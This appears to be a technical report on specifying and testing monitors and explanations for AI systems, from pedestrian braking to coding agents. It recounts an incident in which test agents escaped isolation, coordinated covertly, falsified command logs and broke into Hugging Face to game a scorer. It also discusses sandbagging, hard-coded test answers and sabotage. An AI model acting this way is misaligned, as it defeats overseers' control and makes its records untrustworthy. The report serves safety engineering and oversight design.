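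An explanation can expose a difference between models that their accuracy figures don't show. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks for the same ventilator task, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. The more accurate network gave more weight to age and gender, while the other relied more on the factors that doctors use. A regulator who had only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the network with 86.5% accuracy is less biased, because a model can ignore gender and still treat men and women unfairly.

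Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but can't establish safety on their own. An explanation describes what the network does, and a doctor still has to judge whether that is medically right. It is also only an approximation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that if an explanation matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. Tests of explanation methods also disagree about which ones are best. The safety case therefore needs performance tests, ordinary checks of the software and often clinical trials. Because the importance ranking averages over all patients, it could also miss a network that relies on sensible factors in general but fails badly for patients with a rare lung disease.

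### Operators and the problem of over-reliance

An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to act on an alarm. McDermid and colleagues report that their feature rankings took one or two minutes to produce on a modest computer. That delay is acceptable for a decision about the next hour of ventilation, but too long to help a driver. They doubt that drivers would benefit from explanations during a journey, even instant ones.

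Experiments have often found that explanations don't help people spot a model's mistakes, even when there is time to read them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. When the model used few features, people who could see its workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

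In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people who were about as accurate as the AI advising them. The AI's advice helped them judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, but adding explanations gave no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. It matters more to a safety monitor than average accuracy does, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer who rejects an answer chooses the opposite one. (The figures are invented.)

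| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78% | 10 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 81% | 5 |

The explanations raise accuracy by three points because the reviewer rejects fewer right answers. However, they also halve the number of errors the reviewer catches, and catching errors was the reason for having a reviewer. An experiment on an oversight system should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

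In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A more consistent explanation can therefore be worse for safety, because it lacks the contradictions that would have made the reader doubt a wrong answer.

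A wider review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks, and most of the people in such experiments are not trained operators responsible for the outcome. Still, the review gives little reason to assume that an explanation will make a human reviewer reliable.

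#### Explanations that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) accounts for these disappointing results by arguing that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check whether the answer is correct. Knowing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. Solving a large maze is hard, for instance, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall.

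Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, in which an AI helped people solve mazes. Over-reliance on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. This suggests that designers can reduce over-reliance by making the AI's answers easier to check.

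If a monitor reports that a coding agent "sent the customer file to an outside address at 14:02", the operator can compare the alarm with the network log in a minute. An alarm that "the agent's behaviour resembles data theft" gives the operator nothing to check. The first alarm gives less information about the agent's reasons, but it is more useful to the person who must act, and it does not depend on whether the agent's stated reasons would pass a faithfulness test.

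Fok and Weld add that for many tasks, no kind of explanation makes the system's answer easy to check. The ventilator network is a likely example. A nurse can check the sedation score in an explanation against the patient's chart. That confirms the input but doesn't show whether the patient can breathe unaided, which nobody may know until the tube is out.

### When a fixed response is better

If the correct response to an alarm is always the same, the operator doesn't need a reason before it begins. Emergency braking is the obvious case. For slower systems, the designer can compare the cost of acting at once with the cost of waiting for a review. Let p be the share of alarms that are correct, F the cost of an unnecessary pause, D the damage that a real problem does per minute, and t the length of a review in minutes. If reviewers always judge correctly, pausing at once is cheaper on average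 when

(1 − p)F < pDt

In the earlier example of 1,000 agent sessions, 27% of alarms were correct. Suppose that an unnecessary pause costs £50 and a review takes ten minutes. If a real problem does £20 of damage a minute, pausing immediately costs an average of £36.50 per alarm, while waiting for the review costs £54. The monitor should therefore pause the agent first, even though most of its alarms are false. If the damage is only £2 a minute, waiting costs £5.40 and the review should come first. Waiting costs more than these figures if reviewers sometimes dismiss real alarms.

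A designer can also have the monitor pause the system and give a person the evidence for deciding whether to restart it. The person has time to check the explanation while the system is paused, and a mistake in the first few minutes does less harm. This still leaves a person in charge where the law requires human oversight. It works only if pausing is safe, as it usually is for a coding agent but not for an aircraft in flight.

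An alarm at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in illustrates the value of a fixed response. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but could install software packages through a shared service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June 2026 because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the agents and found them using Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

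On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable, a second alarm led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages through Artifactory, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

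The people who handled the first alarm already had a fairly accurate description of what the agents were doing. They lacked a rule that any agent that leaves its permitted area must be stopped, whatever the reason. A more detailed explanation might even have reassured them, since the agents were only trying to pass their test. OpenAI says in hindsight that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents in July used a different vulnerability.

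### Investigators and the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators have more time than operators and more questions to answer. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. It would cover how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and which parts of its training led to the misbehaviour.

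METR carried out a narrower investigation of the July break-in. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

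The agents' motive was unclear at first. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and that they may not have thought of this as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Hugging Face presumably had records of what the agents did on its servers but not of their reasoning.

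METR reached a different conclusion on both points. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the piece of data they had to submit as proof of success. But they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

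The table compares what an investigator could infer from the agents' commands alone with what METR learned by also reading their messages and reasoning.

| Question | From commands alone | With messages and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | They wanted something in its private data, perhaps the answers | They mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked |
| Did they know it was wrong? | Unclear | Agents recognised that it was out of scope and unethical |
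| Why did they tamper with their records? | Perhaps to hide from OpenAI's staff | In the cases METR saw, to fool the automated scorer |
| Why did some agents disable their own targets? | Perhaps by mistake | They risked failing their own task to gather information for the group |

The third row matters most for OpenAI's response. An investigator who found altered records could reasonably suspect that the agents were hiding their actions from people, which would be more serious than trying to cheat a scorer. METR found no case where an agent said its reason was to deceive people. OpenAI had never set up the scorer's check of the transcripts, and an investigator who knew this but had only the commands would have struggled to explain why the agents went to so much trouble.

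The comparison doesn't measure how much the private reasoning added, because the agents' messages to each other also revealed a great deal. In one message, an agent openly asked another whether a technique could fake a command's output. The claim about motive is more credible than one supported only by the chain of thought, because the agents could already generate their flags and so had little reason to steal answers. Agents working alone would have left no such messages, and investigators would have had to rely much more on the chain of thought.

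#### When the record of actions is false

Investigators usually trust a log of commands more than an agent's account of itself. In this incident, the agents had learned to falsify the log. They broke out of their containers, the isolated environments they ran in, and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, a command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent noted in its chain of thought that the trick had worked.

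METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it noticed were small tests in which the steps needed to set up the trick were still visible, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. Investigators can't count on future agents leaving their chains of thought unaltered. Records that the agent can't change, such as network logs kept on a separate system, provide a check on both its commands and its reasoning.

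#### The limits of the investigation

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits. One automated search for falsified commands missed those from the agent that had started the message board. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

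OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. METR says the removals didn't affect anything important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other circumstances.

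Their remit also excluded how training had produced this behaviour. An agent's chain of thought can give its reasons for joining an attack, but may not reveal why training made those reasons persuasive. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory in May, during training, and the research model behind most of the July attack was trained while agents could do this. This may have taught the model to look for other agents and work with them. To find out, investigators would need the training records and probably a second model trained without the message board.

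## Writing the explanation requirement

Once designers have chosen what a monitor should receive, they have to write it into the specification that suppliers build to and testers check against. A requirement such as "The system shall be explainable" is no use here because it doesn't specify who will read the explanation, what they have to decide, or how often they may be wrong. The supplier of a pedestrian detector could comply by attaching a highlighted picture to each detection, even if the picture had nothing to do with what the network had learned, and no test could prove that the supplier had failed to meet the requirement.

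Vague requirements cause trouble elsewhere in machine learning. An engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues recalled a decision to collect training data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another complaint was that requiring images to contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road.

A safety requirement can be testable without mentioning explanation, for example "when the detector misses a person in the car's path, the monitor shall start the brakes within 0.3 seconds in at least 95% of encounters". An explanation belongs in the specification only if the monitor can't meet such a requirement without it, or if someone else needs it for another purpose.

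### The items in a requirement

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines controlled by AI, lists five things to specify for each monitored condition:

- the assumption or constraint being monitored
- the signal used to assess it, and how often the signal updates
- the threshold or rule that shows the assumption no longer holds
- the response and its deadline
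- who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event.

This list is good but has no error rates, so a monitor that missed half of the unsafe cases could still comply. The survey separately covers failures of the monitor itself, such as stale information, a service interruption or too many alerts, and recommends that designers specify what happens when they occur. The template below combines these points and adds the error rates and the reader.

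| Item | What the designer writes down |
|---|---|
| Monitored property | A statement that is true or false at a given moment, and the conditions in which the monitor must judge it |
| Information supplied | Each signal, its source and how often it arrives |
| Reader | The program that receives the information, or the person, with their training and available time |
| Decision rule | The threshold or instructions that turn the information into an alarm |
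| Deadline | The longest acceptable time from the start of the unsafe condition to the response |
| Tolerated errors | The highest acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, and what counts as one case |
| Response | What happens after an alarm, and who may cancel it |
| Loss of information | What happens if a signal is missing, late or worse than it was in the tests |

The designer can fill in the rows in a different order. It is easiest to choose the response right after the property, because the time the response takes determines the deadline. The tolerated errors come next, since they depend on the consequences of a miss and a false alarm. The designer should choose the information last, starting with whatever is easiest to supply and checking whether it can look identical in safe and unsafe cases. If the monitor can't reach the tolerated error rates, the designer adds another kind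 of information and tries again.

For explanations that people will read, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, suggest starting instead with the audience, the possible harm, the law and the operational need. They then consider the available tools, and require an explanation only if its benefits exceed its costs. Some of the seven kinds of cost they list are easy to overlook. For example, a detailed explanation can help people game the system, and keeping a log of every decision can conflict with privacy rules that require early deletion.

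Beaudouin and colleagues give image recognition in a self-driving car as a case where explanation has high benefits, because it could help find the cause of a crash. But this helps an investigator after the crash. The car's monitor and the investigator need separate requirements, because the monitor has only a fraction of a second to use an explanation, while the investigator may have months.

#### Requirements that software can check

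He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, show how precise such requirements can be. Like Sharifi and colleagues, they study a neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centreline of a runway. They wrote 28 requirements as logical formulas, which a conventional program checks during operation. One is that the aircraft must not be too far to the right and pointing further right for more than, say, ten seconds. Another limits how fast the network's estimates may change. If the network breaks a requirement, the program can switch to a second network or to a simpler fallback. A further requirement limits how often it can switch back and forth.

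None of these requires a readable explanation while the aircraft is moving, though an explanation helped in writing one of them. In simulated runs, the system's success rate dropped after 2 p.m. The images showed that the cause was the aircraft's shadow on the runway, as the network had trained only on images from 9 a.m. He and Schumann therefore allow the system to run only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., although this still includes half an hour after the drop. The monitor needs only a clock to enforce this limit, but the shadow also depends on the season and the direction of the runway, so the same hours might be wrong at another airport.

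The requirements tolerate brief violations to avoid too many false alarms. However, He and Schumann set no limits on misses or false alarms. A tester could therefore confirm that each formula works as written, but not that the 28 formulas together catch enough dangerous runs.

### How rare events limit the false alarm rate

A monitor with a 1% false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms if unsafe runs are rare. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor's true positive rate is 95%. In a million runs, it catches 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

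If p is the share of unsafe runs, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the precision P is

P = pT/(pT + (1 − p)F)

A designer who knows what precision the reviewers need can solve this for the false positive rate:

F = T × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P

For half of the alarms to be real, F must be 0.95 × 0.0001/0.9999, or about 0.0095%. The table gives other targets for the same monitor.

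| Share of alarms that are real | False positive rate | False alarms per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94% | 1% | 9,999 |
| 10% | 0.086% | 855 |
| 50% | 0.0095% | 95 |
| 90% | 0.0011% | 11 |

Few monitors could get near a 0.0095% false-alarm rate alone while still catching 95% of unsafe runs, which is one reason developers use them in layers. Suppose the monitor with the 1% rate passes its alarms to a second monitor, which confirms 97% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 92 real alarms and 100 false ones then reach a person. The designer has to set the second monitor's rates for runs the first has already flagged, which are likely to be harder than average to classify because even the safe ones looked suspicious.

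The precision needed depends on the response. In the earlier example of pausing an agent, an unnecessary pause cost £50 and a review took ten minutes. At a precision of 0.94%, pausing before the review is worthwhile only if a real problem does more than about £526 of damage a minute. At 50%, the threshold is £5 a minute.

The share of unsafe runs is usually a guess. If the true share were one in 100,000, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.0095% would have a precision of 9%, not 50%. A requirement for the monitor should therefore limit the two error rates, which don't depend directly on that share. A separate requirement can limit the number of alarms that reviewers receive in a day.

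The designer also has to define what counts as one case. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour. If each image counts as a case, a false positive rate of 0.0095% means almost seven false alarms an hour, which no driver would put up with. For a car, it makes more sense to count misses per encounter with a pedestrian and false alarms per hour of driving.

### A pedestrian monitor that needs no readable explanation

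This requirement is for the car with emergency braking, and its figures are invented. The designer has found that glare can hide a person from the ordinary camera and has added a thermal one.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monitored property | A person is in the car's path, within stopping distance, and the detector reports nobody there. This applies at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain, in low sun and in air above 30°C |
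| Information supplied | The detector's output and a thermal image, both 20 times a second, plus speed and steering angle |
| Reader | Software in the car |
| Decision rule | The thermal camera shows a person-shaped object in the path in three images in a row, and the detector reports nobody at that position |
| Deadline | The brakes start to act within 0.3 seconds of the property becoming true |
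| Tolerated errors | At most 5% of these encounters missed in each listed condition, and at most one unnecessary braking per 1,000 hours of driving |
| Response | Full braking, without confirmation from anyone |
| Loss of information | If the thermal image is missing, frozen or blocked for half a second, the car limits itself to 30 km/h and warns the driver |

At 50 km/h the car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. If a driver spent two seconds reading an explanation first, the car would travel about 28 metres in that time, and braking would still be the right response.

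The requirement lists hot weather because a thermal camera has trouble telling a person from a road surface of about the same temperature. If the designer allowed results to be averaged over all conditions, a monitor that barely works in hot weather could still meet the requirement because of good results on cool nights.

The last row matters because a broken thermal camera raises no alarms, just like a working one on an empty street. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance to about 36% of its original length, since that distance grows with the square of the speed. But the car still depends on the detector alone, so slowing down only partly makes up for losing the camera. The monitor can also fail because of the system it watches. The functional safety manager whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed warned that when a safety-critical component shares a computer with one that isn't,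 engineers have to protect the critical component's memory and communications from the other component.

### An agent monitor that needs reasoning for one property

A developer wants to monitor a coding agent for three things: sending data outside its permitted area, writing code that merely returns the expected test answers, and deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A single requirement that "the monitor shall read the agent's reasoning" would treat all three alike. The table lists them separately, again with invented figures.

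| Item | Data sent outside | Stored test answers | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | Commands, and a network log that the agent can't change | The finished code and the tests | The test questions, the answers and the full chain of thought |
| Reader | A program, then a language model | A language model | A language model told to look for underperformance, then a person |
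| Deadline | 5 seconds | Before the code joins the main program | Before anyone uses the test result |
| Misses tolerated | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| False alarms tolerated | 0.0095% of safe runs | 1% of honest programs | 5% of honest tests |
| Response | Pause the agent, and end the run unless a person clears it within 30 minutes | Reject the code | Discard the result and repeat the test |
| Loss of information | Pause the agent if the log stops for 10 seconds | Reject the code | Record the test as "not assessed" |

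The first two properties show up in the agent's actions or its code, so the developer can leave out the chain of thought if the monitors reach the required rates without it. The monitor needs the chain of thought for the third property because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can produce the same answer. The requirement also includes an instruction to look for underperformance, because OpenAI's general-purpose monitor did badly without one.

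A 5% false alarm rate is acceptable when a false alarm only means repeating a test. Pausing working agents for no reason is more disruptive, and data leaks should be rare, so the first column uses the 0.0095% rate from the calculation above.

OpenAI has a similar default for its own alerts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly makes stopping the default when staff are uncertain. The example goes further by pausing the agent during those 30 minutes, because an agent could copy a great deal of data in that time.

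If the chain of thought is empty, or the supplier provides only a summary, the monitor finds no sign of underperformance. The developer might then take a low score as proof that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The "not assessed" rule prevents this error because such a test can't count as evidence either way. Some models will often leave little or no reasoning, and the developer may be unable to assess them for this property at all. It would still have the other two checks.

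The 20% limit covers only underperformance that the developer can produce for a test, normally by instructing a model to do badly. A model that underperformed without being told to might write less about it. The developer should also commit to not training the agent against this monitor's verdicts, because the agent could learn to stop writing down the evidence.

The developer can also check the reasoning for plans to send data outside, which could reveal them before the agent acts. But the safety of the data shouldn't depend on this check, since the agent can act without writing down a plan.

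### What regulators and standards ask for

#### Aviation

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". That phrase is too vague to test a system against, but the paper's suggested questions for applicants come closer to being testable. They cover the limits of the intended operating conditions, how the applicant handles alerts, explanations and overrides, and whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong.

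EASA also provides for systems that nobody can explain well enough. He and Schumann reproduce two objectives from its 2021 guidance. SRM-01 requires the applicant to determine whether the work on explainability and the learning process is sufficient or whether the system needs additional risk mitigation. SRM-02 requires the applicant to put that mitigation in place. He and Schumann offer their runtime requirements as a way to meet both. A monitor with a reliable fallback can therefore make up for some missing explanation, which suits the pedestrian example well. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists both explainability and safety risk mitigation among the elements of EASA's current framework.

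The current texts are still proposals, so an applicant can use them to plan but can't yet treat their wording as final. EASA published NPA 2025-07, its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025. In June 2026 it released the third version of its technical guidance for a ten-week consultation. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale.

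#### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against over-reliance, and override or stop it.

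These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Aircraft and cars come under their own safety rules. Both articles belong to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to that section, and the rules for cars have to take it into account.

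Neither article sets a deadline or an error rate, so the designer has to supply them. For Article 14, the designer could require a trained operator to stop the agent within 60 seconds of an alarm in 95% of unannounced drills. The experiments on over-reliance described earlier are a good reason to test this with real operators rather than assume an explanation will be enough.

#### Technical standards

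IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is easier to test. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, for example, a person can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief answer immediately. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. A tester can check whether these functions exist. But the answers may not give the system's actual reasons, so a designer who needs those has to add a separate requirement.

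Five of the people in the car industry whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but nothing similar for software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 after those interviews, fills part of the gap. It covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the whole vehicle, support them with evidence, and keep checking them once the vehicle is on the road. It doesn't prescribe one level of explanation or one error rate for every monitor, and probably couldn't, given how much the two examples above differ.

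### Five indicators for chains of thought

A language model's developer can run its own tests on the chain of thought, but a customer or regulator depends on what the developer discloses. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should report, one for each condition that chain-of-thought monitoring relies on.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
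| Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, for different kinds of task |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, each aimed at a different way in which reasoning can misrepresent the computation |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor, and how the tested monitor differs from the one in use |
| Uplift | Detection with actions only, with reasoning only and with both |

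The five indicators came from 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how informative it was and whether an outsider could verify it. The scorers admit that they defined only the ends of the scale, so close decisions depended on their own judgement. The first indicator includes the architecture because a model could keep producing a chain of thought while relying on it less and less. Access to the raw text also lets outsiders check the other four.

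Davies and Bearman then audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three received a "full" mark for uplift and "partial" marks for the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the complete set is feasible, because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is a generous reading, given the partial marks. Even the full marks look doubtful, because the proposal asks for results from all three monitor scopes, while Davies and Bearman describe Anthropic as comparing monitors only with and without the reasoning.

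The detection indicator has a bigger gap because it counts the harmful behaviours that the monitor misses but omits the false positive rate. A monitor that flagged every run would therefore get a perfect result. A customer should request both rates for the property it cares about and the monitor it will use.

Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to developers, partly to make the indicators harder to game, but this means two developers' figures may not be comparable. Davies and Bearman want outsiders with deeper access to repeat the audit. Such access has some precedent, since several developers have shared raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

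An indicator also doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability that a model must meet. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway, which Davies and Bearman think suggests that concern for reputation may not be enough. They describe two proposals that would require more of developers. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to publish which architectures could reduce monitorability and what evidence would rule that out. They also want outsiders to verify the length of the computations each model can do without readable intermediate steps. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

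Shah and Dragan's idea could become a testable requirement with a few additions. For example, the share of unsafe runs caught by a monitor with the full context might be allowed to fall by at most 5 percentage points from the previous model, on the same tasks and at the same false positive rate. If it fell further, the developer would have to restrict the new model's use or find another source of information. OpenAI has not specified its own limit on further decline, so nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

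### Putting the requirement into a safety case

A monitor that meets its requirement provides only part of the evidence a safety case needs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about using them for the most advanced AI models is only beginning.

For the coding agent, the main claim might be that a particular version of the model is acceptably safe for writing code in one company's systems. A supporting claim would be that the company can stop data leaks in time, with the first column of the agent requirement and its test results as evidence. The argument would also include its assumptions, such as that the agent can't alter the network log. If the agent later found a way to alter the log, the company would know which claim no longer held.

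*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering what the pieces have in common. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of cases of underperformance. If their misses were independent, only 1% of cases would escape both. But if both monitors read the same chain of thought, and it is empty in 8% of these cases, at least 8% will escape both. The safety case should therefore count the monitors as largely one source of evidence.

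The survey also recommends stating which changes would require new evidence. For the agent, these would include a new model version, a supplier's switch from raw reasoning to summaries, and any failure of a kind the tests didn't cover. The last of these happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model built for long tasks failed in ways that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use.

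Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026 while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. A safety case would help with a decision like this if the developer wrote down beforehand what evidence would be enough. A developer that sets the standard after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that those results meet.

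## Testing whether the monitor has enough information

A tester has to find out whether the monitor meets its required error rates and whether it needs all the information it receives. The tester can do both in one experiment by running the same monitor on the same cases, with and without each kind of information, and comparing what it misses.

### The comparison in order

For example, a monitor might have to detect when a coding agent sabotages a configuration file while appearing to repair it. One version of the monitor receives only the agent's commands, and the other also receives the agent's chain of thought. The test has six steps.

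1. Collect recorded runs with and without sabotage, and label them.
2. Run both versions of the monitor on every run, with the same model, instructions and time limit.
3. Give each version its own threshold, so that both flag the same share of safe runs.
4. Compare the unsafe runs that each version misses.
5. Repeat the comparison with a stronger monitor.
6. Repeat it on kinds of sabotage that played no part in building the monitor.

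The labels must not come from the information under test. If a language model labelled the runs by reading the chain of thought, the verdicts of a monitor that also read it would tend to match those labels, and the chain of thought would look more useful than it is. In a staged test, the tester knows which agents had instructions to commit sabotage but still has to check whether they did.

The third step matters because a monitor can catch more misbehavior just by raising more alarms. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a study of training models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, found settings that improved detection but also produced many more false alarms. In one of them, the monitor caught 54.5% of the programs that cheated and flagged 20.1% of those that didn't.

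The tester should set the threshold on one group of safe runs and check it on another, because a threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate on the first group may give a different rate on the second. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) did this with a 5% false positive rate. Both groups need to be fairly large. If a monitor flags 20 of 1,000 safe runs, its actual false positive rate could be from about 1% to 3%.

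When a monitor receives several kinds of information, removing one at a time can mislead the tester about which are needed. Suppose the monitor also receives a network log that shows the same uploads as the command log. Removing either log alone doesn't affect whether the monitor detects uploads, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both leaves it unable to detect them. The tester should therefore also start with the information that is easiest to provide and add the rest one kind at a time.

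### A paired example

Suppose both versions review 200 unsafe runs at the same false positive rate. (The figures are invented.)

| | Caught with reasoning | Missed with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught without reasoning | 140 | 8 | 148 |
| Missed without reasoning | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The monitor catches 85% of the unsafe runs with the reasoning and 74% without it. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the 38 runs on which the versions disagree. If the reasoning made no difference, each version would be expected to win about 19 of them. The test statistic is

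(30 − 8)²/38 ≈ 12.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in one test out of 20 and a value this high in about one out of 2,800, so the gain is very probably real. Its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 17 points around the measured gain of 11.

The reasoning could still be useful even if the result weren't statistically significant. If the versions had disagreed on 20 runs, split 12 to 8, the measured gain would be 2 points, but the data would be compatible with a true gain of up to 6.

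#### Why eight cases were lost

The tester should find out why the monitor missed eight runs with the reasoning that it had caught without it. There are at least three possible causes:

- A language model can give different verdicts on the same input. Running each version several times shows how many of the eight losses are due to chance.
- The version with the reasoning may have needed a higher threshold because the reasoning made some safe runs look suspicious. Runs that were only just above the old threshold then fall below the new one. The raw scores would show this.
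- The agent's reasoning may have talked the monitor out of a correct alarm, for instance by describing the sabotage as a routine repair.

The last cause is the most serious, because other agents could do the same, on purpose or by accident. The tester could use both versions and raise an alarm if either flags a run. This would catch 178 of the 200 runs, or 89%, but it could almost double the false positive rate. The tester would then have to raise both thresholds to return to the permitted rate, and measure again.

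### Missing information or a weak reader

Neither version caught the other 22 runs. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why a chain of thought can be inadequate for a monitor: the relevant information may be missing, or it may be in a form the monitor can't interpret. They add that some omissions are harmless. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can supply that step can still follow the working.

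Trying a stronger monitor helps distinguish missing information from a monitor's failure to use it. The stronger monitor could be a larger language model, the same model with more time, or an expert with precise instructions. If it catches 15 of the 22 runs at the same false positive rate, the information was there and the original monitor failed to use it. Anwar and colleagues expect that monitors with more capacity and computation will fail less often to recognise what they are meant to detect. If the agent may be writing in a private code, the tester can also try a copy of the agent's own model as the monitor.

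If no reader finds anything, the information is probably missing, though a better reader might still find something. A safe run with nearly the same record as a missed run would be more direct evidence that it is missing. The designer would then have to give the monitor other information.

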